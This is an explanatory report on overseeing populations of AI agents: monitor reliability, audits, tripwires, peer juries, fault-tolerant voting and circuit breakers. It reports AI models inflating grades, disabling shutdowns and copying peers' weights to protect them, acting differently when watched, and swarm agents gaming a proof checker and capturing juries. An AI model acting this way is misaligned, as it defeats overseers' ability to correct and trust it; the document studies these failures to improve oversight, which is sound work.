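Monitors could also fail together because they favour the agents they are meant to judge. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on an experiment at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song. It tested seven models from six companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each played a "critic agent" at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and had to either grade another model's work or manage the files containing that model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the critic did its job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. The critic learned about its relationship with that model from documents in its workspace, and nobody asked it to protect anyone.

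All seven models protected the other model at significant rates. Some raised its grades above the shutdown threshold, some changed settings to disable the shutdown, and some copied its weights to another server. In some cases, the critic graded accurately only when it thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing the task and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. The models also protected peers they had a bad history with, though less often.

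Since models from six companies behaved this way, choosing a monitor from another family may not prevent it. But the researchers built every scenario around a shutdown, and the highest rates came from particular models under particular conditions. They don't know the cause. The models may have been playing a role, imitating stories in their training data, or applying too broad an idea of harm. Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier found that models almost stopped scheming to save themselves once the prompt no longer stressed the importance of their goal, but Song says her team's prompts contained no such language. Gemini 3.1 Pro also copied weights frequently when the team ran the scenario in software that companies use for real agents.

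The result matters most for an AI manager whose verdict decides whether another model keeps running. The experiment did not test a monitor that only blocks a single command. A company could reduce the risk by not telling the monitor the consequences of a bad verdict, although a capable model might guess them.

### Who checks the monitor?

If a company doubts its monitor, it can add a second one to check the first, but then it needs a reason to trust the second. A third would raise the same problem. The company can end this regress only with a check that doesn't depend on the same kind of judgement.

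An audit is one such check. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside an AI company and test specific claims about its monitors, for example that they cover all internal use, would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and can themselves be trusted. A first pilot is under way with OpenAI. Testing the claim about coverage takes little skill. An auditor who had asked in early July 2026 which monitors were running on the ExploitGym tests would have learned that the chain-of-thought monitors were not running. But an auditor inside a company works with the access it grants, as the investigators from METR and Redwood did.

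Planted test cases measure more directly whether a monitor works. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, takes real records of coding agents and inserts failures from a library of more than 40 kinds. Because the testers know what they inserted, they don't need to be better than the monitor at detecting failures. They can also spend far more time and computing power on each record than a monitor in daily use could.

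Apollo tried this on Anthropic's monitor. It showed Anthropic some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But planted cases are weak evidence about failures that nobody has thought to plant. Even for familiar kinds of failure, a monitor that catches all of 100 planted cases could still be missing up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

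Simple rules underneath the AI layer don't rely on judgement. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that lets the company's coding agent reach expected destinations, blocks forbidden ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An agent can't get past a blocklist by persuasion, so overseers need to verify only that the software enforces the list. Even that can be hard, as the ExploitGym tests showed when agents got around a rule against internet access through unknown flaws in the package store.

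OpenAI is also adding tripwires. A tripwire might be a false password that no agent needs for its task, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Tripwires don't require anyone to interpret what the agent was thinking, but they work only if an agent comes across one and doesn't recognise it as a decoy.

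## Distributed oversight by many parties

Most AI monitors that companies use today have a single owner, who decides what they read and what happens after an alarm. An alternative is to divide oversight among several parties, so that a problem one party misses or ignores can still reach someone able to stop it.

### Sensors, local judges and peers

Suppose the online shop grows to ten branches, each with its own agents and notes file. "Distributed" oversight might mean three different things here. Each branch could send its figures to head office, which makes every decision. Each branch could have a manager who could pause its agents. Or the agents could inspect one another's tips and delete the harmful ones.

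If a company's ten branches all send figures on their AI agents to head office, monitoring is still central. Branch managers know their own customers and can act within minutes, but none of them sees the other nine branches. Agents that check one another are closest to the behavior being monitored and work at the same speed as the agents they check. However, they belong to the population they oversee, so they may copy the misbehavior they are meant to catch.

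Job titles can hide which arrangement a company has. If branch managers need head office's permission to pause an agent, they are only sensors.

### The DeepMind research swarm

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes agents that began to police each other without being asked. To see how a large group would collaborate on mathematics, the researchers started 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, and presented them as peers at a scientific conference. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had randomly assigned mathematical personas, and their 71 problems ranged from easy exercises to open questions.

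The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. When an automatic checker accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and permanently closed the problem to everyone else. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the checker would catch it. But the checker tested only whether the proof compiled, avoided a few forbidden commands and left the fixed text alone. It did not test whether the theorem still meant the same thing.

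The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found that it could make a theorem trivially true without the checker noticing. Its fake proofs went into the library, where agents looking for useful techniques worked out the trick and copied it. In 27 minutes, the swarm produced fake proofs for the other 34 problems. Honest solutions had arrived about every 92 seconds and the fakes arrived about every 48, so anyone watching only the score would have thought the research was speeding up.

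The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and tried to stop the others |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

One agent that turned to cheating had feared losing credit, but after seeing fake solutions accepted, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another set out to beat the cheats with honest mathematics, but began cheating too after they kept taking its problems. Every fake solution removed a problem from the pool, so agents that stayed honest had fewer and fewer to work on.

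One whistleblower, prover-beta, examined the library, told three other agents that the proofs were fake, demanded disqualifications and stopped work in protest. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw in a private test but did not exploit it. It warned everyone on the public board, reported the bug and left. A third guessed that the exercise was a test of the agents' honesty but still asked the organisers to reopen the problems.

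### Why the protest failed

The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. They carried out some of the five steps of oversight. They detected the pattern and described it correctly, and several decided what should be done, but they had no way to act. Clark reports that they could not dispute a solution, remove a fake from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. They sent their complaints to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over.

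A boycott could not help either, because an agent that stopped work left more problems for the cheats. Some of the protest also came too late. Prover-rho's public warning described all the problems as already solved.

Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that the agents could recognise and object to cheating but lacked the tools to stop it. A power to quarantine suspect proofs and reopen their problems would have addressed both causes of the spread, because other agents could not have learned the trick from the library and honest agents would not have run out of work.

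Removing the agents' channels would have been a cruder remedy. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* argues that this would have ended the audit without preventing the cheating. That is true of prover-theta, which found the trick alone. But the other agents learned it mostly from the library, so without the library the trick would probably have spread more slowly. The whistleblowers would also have had no evidence to examine.

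### What a single run can show

One run is enough to show that agents can start cheating, and start resisting cheating, without anyone telling them to, but it can't show how often this happens. Even if it happened in only one run in 20, a researcher who tried once would have a 5% chance of seeing it.

The 100 agents are also not 100 independent observations, because they shared a library and their behaviour depended on when prover-theta made its discovery. If the trick had spread over three hours instead of 27 minutes, many of the unaware agents would have come across it and joined one of the other groups. The 62% who were unaware therefore partly reflect how fast the trick spread. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, 24 (63%) resisted, but that figure could change if the unaware agents had to choose.

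The researchers repeated the experiment, and both tbreak and The Next Web report that the same split between groups appeared in independent runs, so a fluke is unlikely. The repeated runs don't show that other models, tasks or rewards would produce the same split. To find out whether the whistleblowers failed because they lacked powers, researchers also had to compare swarms with and without those powers.

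### Ostrom's principles

Paglieri and colleagues treat the library as a commons, a resource that many can use and any of them can spoil. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage commons such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share, and DeepMind's swarm had few of them.

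| Ostrom's principle | In the swarm |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Present |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Weak: the first accepted proof won, even if it was fake |
| Users can help to change the rules | Absent |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Partly present: any agent could inspect the library, but none had the job |
| Penalties start small and grow | Absent |
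| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Absent |
| Outside authorities respect users' right to organise | Weak: agents could protest, but their decisions had no force |
| Large systems consist of smaller ones in layers | Absent |

The paper recommends graduated sanctions, conflict resolution and giving agents a say in the rules. Under graduated sanctions, an agent that submits a fake proof might at first lose only the credit for that proof. After a second fake, other agents might have to check all its work, and after a third it might have to leave. A small first penalty does little damage if the accusation is wrong, and it gives the offender a reason to stop before the next penalty.

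It is uncertain how well this carries over to AI agents, since a penalty can't deter an agent that will have stopped running before the penalty takes effect. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls for AI systems with "normative competence", the ability to notice a social sanction, work out which behaviour caused it and change that behaviour. But according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), nobody knows whether signs of disapproval from other agents change what an agent does later. Removing a fake proof, by contrast, works even if the agent that wrote it learns nothing from the removal.

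### Giving agents the power to punish

Google DeepMind has since tried giving agents such powers. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports on the resulting paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December. The researchers again used 100 agents and 71 problems, but most agents used newer Gemini 4 models. The study included more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions.

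Without the new powers, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent, compared with 48% (34 of 71) in the original swarm. With the powers, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender, and punished no honest agents, though nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. This is much better evidence than the first study provided that the whistleblowers had failed because they lacked these powers.

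The system broke down when about half the population formed a dishonest coalition. The coalition took over the juries of agents that decided penalties and used them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted takeover better.

A simple calculation suggests why the danger is greatest near half. Suppose the system picks each juror at random, and a majority of the jury decides.

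| Dishonest share of the population | Chance of a dishonest majority on a jury of 5 | On a jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14%, as in the first swarm | 2% | 0.04% |
| One third | 21% | 9% |
| Half | 50% | 50% |

Larger juries protect an honest majority, but they don't help when half the agents are dishonest. Expulsions then make the balance unstable. If a coalition of 50 in a population of 100 gets ten honest agents expelled, it holds 50 of the remaining 90 places and is more likely to control the next jury. Honest juries can shift the balance the other way by expelling coalition members, so the side that wins the first few cases has an advantage in the rest.

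### Independent overseers and separate powers

Outsiders are harder for a coalition to outvote. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, proposes that several independent bodies should have the authority to monitor markets of AI agents, investigate incidents and intervene. The paper starts from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. Tests of single agents could miss this, so the paper calls for overseeing the network as well.

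The overseers would be trained and certified people, with certified software to help them handle the volume. They would be part of a four-layer system: market rules, safety standards for each agent, active oversight, and outside regulation. The authors expect the system to be robust if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

Some of the rules would take effect before any overseer reached a verdict. Circuit breakers would respond to signs of trouble, such as a sudden increase in transactions between agents. They might first slow down a few very active agents or charge them more, and pause the whole market only in an emergency. An agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. In the research swarm, a circuit breaker could have frozen the library when agents suddenly began solving difficult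 problems twice as fast.

Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact triggers from the agents, which might otherwise learn to stay just below them. This secrecy conflicts with Ostrom's principle that users should help to make the rules. A compromise would be to publish what agents must not do but keep secret which measurements lead to an inspection, as tax authorities do.

The proposal still needs some central machinery, such as a register that links each agent to a legal owner. The paper warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of this machinery and use it against its purpose. It also acknowledges that many of the proposed measures still need development.

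Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that different institutions should hold different powers to guard against capture. Baronchelli starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that people could escape disorder only by submitting to one sovereign. For AI agents, Baronchelli instead expects a few platforms to act as sovereigns, each with tight control over its own agents, and nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms.

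Financial markets already divide powers to some extent. An exchange can suspend trading, a regulator can investigate and impose fines, and a court can overturn the regulator's decision. Someone who captured the exchange could stop trades or let bad ones through, but could not decide appeals. Baronchelli's proposed test is whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

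People may not know they have cause to complain. Baronchelli recounts Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In some runs, a stronger model represented some people and a weaker one represented others. People with the stronger model got better deals, but those with the weaker one did not notice, and the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost equally. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker. A body that only answered complaints would never have learned of the difference, so at least one institution needs the power to compare results across owners. This need is also the main argument for having a central body.

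### Reaching agreement when some members are faulty

If several overseers share a decision, they need a way to agree on it even when some of them are broken or dishonest. Computer scientists call a fault arbitrary, or Byzantine, if the faulty member may do anything at all, including telling different members different things. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that tolerating f arbitrary faults takes at least

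n = 3f + 1

members. A group of 100 can therefore tolerate 33.

The reason is easiest to see when votes may arrive late. Suppose 100 overseers vote on whether to pause a population. Up to f of them may be faulty and never vote, so the others can't insist on more than 100 − f votes before they act. Any two sets of 100 − f voters have at least 100 − 2f members in common. The group could split, with some overseers pausing agents and others letting them run, if one set voted to pause and another voted to continue. Honest overseers vote only one way, so everyone in both sets would have to be faulty. The group can rule this out only if the overlap is larger than the number of faults:

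100 − 2f > f, or f < 33⅓.

If 33 members of a group of 100 are faulty, a decision requires 67 votes. Any two sets of 67 voters share at least 34 members, so at least one shared member is honest. If 34 members are faulty, a decision can require no more than 66 votes, and two sets of 66 voters could share only 32 members, all of whom could be faulty.

The number of faulty members a group can tolerate depends on what those members can do. If they can only stop responding, a group of 100 can tolerate 49 of them. Digital signatures, which prevent members from misreporting each other's votes, also let the group tolerate more faulty members, provided that messages arrive within a known time.

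Agreement does not guarantee that the decision is right. The research swarm had 14 cheating agents, well below the limit of 33, but only 24 agents had objected to the fake proofs. If removing a proof had required 67 votes, the swarm could not have removed any until at least 43 of the unaware agents had stopped their own work to check. A jury is useful because it requires a few agents to check the proofs.

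### Why copies of one model can break the limit

The 3f + 1 rule gives the number of faults a group can tolerate, but it doesn't make faults less likely. Suppose each of 100 overseers has a 5% chance of misjudging a particular message. If their mistakes are independent, about five will be wrong, and there is practically no chance of exceeding the limit of 33. If they are copies of one model with the same context, they might all be right 95% of the time and all wrong the other 5%. The average number of mistakes is five in both cases, but the copies exceed the limit on about one message in 20.

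Three models would not be enough, because one of them would have to supply at least 34 of the 100 overseers, and its failure alone could exceed the limit. With four models and 25 copies of each, the group could survive the failure of any one model, but not of two. The rule then effectively applies to models instead of copies, since four members can tolerate one fault. This assumes that the models fail separately, but AI monitors from different companies can share mistakes.

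*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when agents give similar answers, a debate between them can settle on a misconception they all hold.

Copies don't always behave alike, though. DeepMind's 100 agents shared a model and core instructions, yet those that learned of the trick disagreed about using it. They had different personas and had seen different things before they had to choose. In the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% of the agents on the board joined in. A vote among those agents would have approved the attack, and a jury drawn from them would almost certainly have had a majority of attackers.

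### Collusion and false accusations

Agents that check one another can also agree to overlook each other's cheating. Picking jurors at random makes this agreement harder to keep, because an agent can't know who will judge its work. Tomašev and colleagues also propose searching transaction records for signs of collusion, such as circular payments. If most of the population has agreed to collude, neither measure is enough, and the jurors have to come from outside the population.

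In mathematics, an honest agent that suspects a proof is wrong can test it and show anyone the result, so even an outvoted minority can convince an outsider. Honest agents would lack this advantage in fields such as customer service, where it is often a matter of opinion whether one of the shop's agents settled a complaint fairly. The success of DeepMind's juries is therefore weaker evidence about customer service than about proofs.

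False accusations are a danger even when agents don't conspire. In the AI Village, for example, agents voted out a member because of a real technical fault. Where cheating is rare, false accusations can also outnumber true ones, just as an AI monitor's false alarms outnumber its correct ones. Keeping the first penalties small and reversible limits the damage from false accusations.

A population could also require accusers to risk something. Suppose an accuser gains R if a jury upholds the charge and loses a bond B if it does not. An accuser who cares only about these payments and is right with probability q will come forward when qR > (1 − q)B, which means

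q > B/(R + B).

If the bond is four times the reward, the accuser has to be more than 80% sure. A bond that size would not have deterred prover-rho, which had already tested the flaw, but it could silence an agent with a reasonable suspicion and no proof. A bond also can't restrain a coalition that controls the jury, because the coalition's accusations will succeed.

### Who does the checking

Checking takes time, and everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes this problem in scientific peer review, where reviewers face pressure to check less even though they would prefer everyone to check more.

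Adding potential checkers can make the problem worse. In a standard model from game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, n agents each gain b if at least one of them checks, and checking costs an agent c. If all of them follow the same strategy, and none can gain by changing its own, the chance that nobody checks is

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

If the effort of checking is a tenth of the benefit, the chance that no agent checks is 1% with two agents and almost 10% with 100. The agents at DeepMind did better than expected under this model. 24 of them resisted the cheating without any reward, though most of the swarm was busy with its own proofs.

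The usual remedy is to give someone the job of checking. In Törbel, a Swiss village that Ostrom studied, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine. But paying per conviction would tempt a dishonest AI agent to invent offences. Another method, peer prediction, pays reviewers according to how well their reports predict those of other reviewers. It can reward careful work, but as *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* points out, it does not automatically prevent collusion or empty reports. If every reviewer always approves, their reports match perfectly. Copies of one model might all do this without agreeing to. Overseers could catch it by occasionally including a fake proof and seeing which reviewers approve it.

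### Gaps between jurisdictions

All of DeepMind's agents worked on one system, whose owner could have enforced a jury's verdict. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) observes that agents on the open internet may often deal with each other without shared rules or a way to settle disputes. The moderator of the German wiki could delete what OpenAI's agents wrote but could not stop them from writing more. Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* describes the rules for AI itself as a patchwork with no clear centre.

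*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests letting the parties that deal with an agent enforce the rules themselves, so that no single authority has to control every platform. It draws on the case of Cephu, a skilled hunter. Any member of his band, however low in status, could sanction him in everyday dealings until he rejoined the group. Similarly, once someone verified that an AI agent had broken a rule, each of its trading partners would limit what it could do with them, in proportion to the offence, and restore its standing after it made amends.

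The parties would still need to agree on who verifies an offence, and to recognise the offender when it returned. The members of a band know each other by sight, but an owner can delete an agent and start a copy under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want each agent to have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. They also want common minimum standards across countries, so that owners can't move harmful agents to countries with weaker rules. Live governance, in which AI adapts shared rules to each place, could make common standards easier to accept but would not provide a body to enforce them.

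### Slow agreement

The mechanical part of consulting many parties is fast, even compared with a trick that spreads in 27 minutes. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested an automatic system for handling agents' entries in a shared memory. Saving an entry took about 0.5 seconds on average when entries were compatible and 0.84 seconds when they conflicted, not counting the time the models took to write.

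Judging takes longer, but several jurors can work at once. Suppose five agents had each spent two minutes checking every new proof before it entered the library. Checking the 34 fakes would have taken 340 minutes of work. Spread over 27 minutes, that would have occupied about 13 agents, or an eighth of the swarm, and delayed each proof by only a few minutes.

The parties can also separate an urgent, temporary step from the final decision. One juror might have the power to freeze a proof for ten minutes, while only a majority could delete it or penalise its author. The freeze would end automatically unless a majority confirmed it in time. A mistaken freeze does very little harm in a library of proofs, but ten minutes could do real damage in a payment system, so the rules there might require two or three jurors to agree before anything stops.

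Companies and governments take much longer to agree, because people have to read the evidence and consult their superiors. They could agree in advance on which warning signs justify a short freeze, and leave disputes about blame and compensation until afterwards.

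## Steering a population of agents with delayed information

Corrective steering responds to a pattern that someone has detected, as when a juror freezes a suspect proof in DeepMind's library. Preventive steering limits what patterns can form. For example, the library could hold every new proof for ten minutes before other agents can read it. The hold works against tricks that nobody has thought of yet, but it also slows honest agents.

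### How delay limits correction

Corrective steering relies on old information. Let x be the number of early closures per minute in the online shop, above the level its owner accepts. Left alone, x grows at a rate a. The overseer pushes it down in proportion to its size τ minutes ago:

change in x per minute = a·x(now) − k·x(τ minutes ago),

where k is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, any k larger than a brings x down. With a delay, a weak correction falls behind, because it answers an old figure that is smaller than the current one. A strong correction overshoots. When x starts to fall, the overseer is still reacting to the earlier peak and pushes the agents too far, until they leave finished complaints open. The overseer then reacts late to that problem as well, and the swings get wider.

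Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, analyse this equation as a simple case of controlling processes such as diffusion. They show that a suitable k exists only if

aτ < 1.

A cheat that doubles every five minutes has a growth rate of ln(2)/5, or about 0.139 per minute, so the delay τ must be under 1/0.139, or about 7.2 minutes. Stronger corrections require an even shorter delay.

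| Strength of correction | Longest delay for a cheat that doubles every five minutes |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the growth rate | 6.8 minutes |
| 1.5 times | 5.4 minutes |
| 2 times | 4.4 minutes |
| 5 times | 2.0 minutes |

An overseer therefore can't make up for late information by reacting more strongly. In the shop, the trick spread from one agent to thirty in 55 minutes, doubling about every 11 minutes. The limit for the delay τ was about 16 minutes, but the staff took three and a half hours. Their fix worked because deleting the tip and changing the score reduced the growth rate a.

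The equation describes only the early growth of a pattern. A real cheat can't grow forever because it runs out of agents to recruit. If τ is too long, the cheat either takes over the population or its share swings between extremes.

A controller can avoid the limit by acting on a forecast. Kunisch and Rodrigues base each correction on the predicted state when the correction will take effect, allowing for corrections already on the way. This requires a good model of the growth. If overseers assume that a cheat doubles every five minutes and the delay is 30 minutes, the forecast multiplies the latest reading by 64. If the cheat actually doubles every four and a half minutes, the right multiplier is about 102, and the forecast is more than a third too low. Overseers rarely know the growth rate of a new pattern that precisely.

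### Stopping everything

A full stop isn't subject to the condition because its strength doesn't depend on a measurement. Paused agents can't spread anything, so it doesn't matter if the overseer's figures are half an hour old. OpenAI's new procedure, which allows about an hour between a severe alert and a pause, can halt a pattern however fast it spreads. If staff instead made proportional corrections with an hour's delay, they could control only patterns that take more than 42 minutes to double.

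The pause may still come after the harm. A cheat that starts with one agent and spreads to twice as many every five minutes reaches 64 agents in half an hour and more than 4,000 in an hour, if there are that many. Pausing them won't bring back any private data they have copied. It also leaves their memories, files and rewards as they were, so the cheating may resume when they do.

A tight deadline can make a shutdown broader than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Oren Perez in Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026).

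### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Financial markets have the longest record of steering automated populations. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the US regulators' account of the crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., a fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It relied on information that was delayed and a poor measure of market conditions, so it sold faster when panic raised the volume.

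By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. It was designed to trigger when a cascade of orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade, and the market reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

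The exchange had decided in advance what to do, so nobody had to notice the crash or decide to act. This reduced the oversight delay to a computer's reaction time.

The pause covered only one market, and the trouble moved to others. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, published by a securities industry trade association, recounts that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had their own automatic safeguards. These paused the firms' trading too, which removed buyers just as they were needed. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. A pause that makes sense for each firm can do harm when they all pause at once, and owners of AI agents who install the same emergency stop could have the same problem.

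### Evidence for and against circuit breakers

The timing suggests that the pause helped, but there was no comparable market without a pause to check this against. Prices can also recover without a pause. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), a simulation of fast and slow traders, prices recover quickly because of how the fast traders behave. Large price moves bring many of them into the market, and they cancel old orders quickly, so the imbalance doesn't last. The market model in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) also produces rebounds without any outside rule.

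Later pauses have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, the same futures contract fell by its permitted limit of 5% before the stock market opened, and trading in it stopped for five minutes. The largest fund that tracks the index still opened 5.2% down, according to an official note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The pause did not reverse the fall, though prices might have fallen further without it. An advisory committee had already judged that the five-second pause worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports. A pause can interrupt a feedback loop between traders, but those with a good reason to sell will still have one when trading resumes.

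Circuit breakers can also speed up what they are meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the market closed. AI agents that expect a shutdown might likewise rush to finish what they are doing.

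Some price moves are too fast for any human to respond to. Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% within a second and a half, made up of at least ten steps in the same direction. They found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that the king is in checkmate. Crashes shorter than that had a different size distribution from slower ones, which Johnson and colleagues attribute to the absence of people. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release on the later version of the study, Johnson calls programs that crowd into the same behaviour a "cyber mob".

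Speed may not be the only cause of these events. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared them across several years and found that liquidity, the supply of orders that can absorb a trade without a large change in price, played the dominant role. A regulator could therefore reduce these events by making sure that enough buyers and sellers stay in the market, without trying to react to each event.

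### Where the comparison with markets fails

An exchange can define trouble as a price move of six points, but no single number shows every kind of trouble in a population of language-model agents. The exchange can also halt E-mini trading because every trade passes through one system, but halting the official channels would not have stopped OpenAI's test agents, which had made their own channels.

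Markets also have a force that pulls prices back, because someone can profit by buying a share that has become too cheap. In DeepMind's first research swarm, the incentives instead pushed agents further towards cheating. Traders can reconsider and change their orders during a market pause, but a frozen agent can't, so somebody has to change its files, instructions or rewards before it restarts. The copying of private data also can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel trades made at absurd prices.

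Overseers of AI agents have more time to react than stock exchanges do. Language models take seconds or minutes per step, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days. Automatic safeguards therefore don't need to work in milliseconds, and they have time to examine more than one number. But there is little evidence about how well they work. The Cooperative AI Foundation still lists circuit breakers, changes to the timing of agents' actions, and limits on the rate of those actions among the methods it wants researchers to develop.

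### Rate limits and staggered timing

Slowing a pattern's growth gives the overseer more time. Halving the growth rate *a* doubles the permitted delay, which is 7.2 minutes for a cheat that doubles every five minutes and 14.4 minutes for one that doubles every ten. An overseer who needs half an hour to respond would have to ensure that no harmful pattern doubles in less than about 21 minutes.

The limit has to apply to the step that spreads the pattern. In the shop, limiting how many tips an agent can post would have done little, because a single tip could reach every agent. If only one new agent could read the tip every ten minutes, no more than 21 would have read it by 12:35, when the engineer deleted it. Without that limit, thirty agents were using it by 10:00. The same limit would delay a useful tip just as much. A limit on requests would have suited Anthropic's flooded job queue, where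 agents gained nothing from sending so many requests.

Staggering spreads agents' actions over time. If 1,000 agents all check a supplier's price on the hour and react alike, they may all order before any of them can see the effect of the others' orders. If they spread their checks evenly over the hour, one agent acts every 3.6 seconds, and later agents can respond to what earlier ones did. An owner can also update the software on 5% of the agents first and wait at least one oversight delay before updating the rest.

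To benefit from this, the overseer needs accurate records of when each change happened. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) examined an ordinary trading day and found that the delay between a trade and its appearance in the system-wide record varied, and that waves of successive trades appeared at the same moment. An overseer who knows only when reports arrived could mistake a gradual spread for a simultaneous change, and look for a shared cause when one agent had influenced the next.

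### Caps on group size

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) proposes outlawing large swarms of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" at once, but offers no test of that number. A cap limits the damage. If one agent starts cheating and the number of cheating agents doubles every five minutes, the cheat spreads through a group of ten in about 17 minutes and a group of 10,000 in about 66, but it reaches a thousand times as many agents in the larger group.

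Even with a cap on group size, a small group can still go wrong, as Anthropic's three quarrelling programmers did. A cap would also rule out efforts like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It is also hard to define. In the ExploitGym tests, the official group size was one, but the agents formed a large population through their message board. A cap works only if the overseer also controls the channels between groups.

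### Varied models

Populations of similar agents are prone to sudden, large movements. In the market model by Johnson and colleagues, agents crowd into the same strategies when there are more agents than strategies. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of agents, whereas in a varied population they grow with its square root. A hundredfold increase in agents therefore makes the swings 100 times as large instead of ten times.

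In the model, increasing variety by adding agents with random strategies reduces an extreme event by at most 29%. Adding agents that do the opposite of the most popular strategies reduces it about tenfold, but the overseer has to know which strategies are popular. These results come from a simplified market, where strategies are easier to identify than a language model's.

Buying models from several companies may not provide much variety either. Baronchelli cites *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which found that different language models often give similar answers. Variety also has a drawback when agents need to coordinate. The two copies of GPT-3.5 with different rules about ambulances blocked the road.

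Changing agents' instructions is an easier way to change their behaviour, but the effects are unpredictable. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pricing agents built on language models learned to charge high prices without communicating. Small changes to harmless-looking wording in their instructions affected how far prices rose. An overseer could reword instructions to keep prices down, but an owner's choice of wording could also raise them by accident.

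### Channels that overseers provide

Agents that work together need some way to share what they learn. In *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), an essay on the Hugging Face incident, Baronchelli writes that the message board's important feature was that it let one agent's discovery persist and spread. An overseer can control both, for example by making messages expire after an hour, restricting how many agents can read them, or holding each one for inspection before any agent sees it. A 30-minute hold gives a monitor 30 minutes to find a harmful tip before any agent can copy it, however fast the tip would have spread afterwards.

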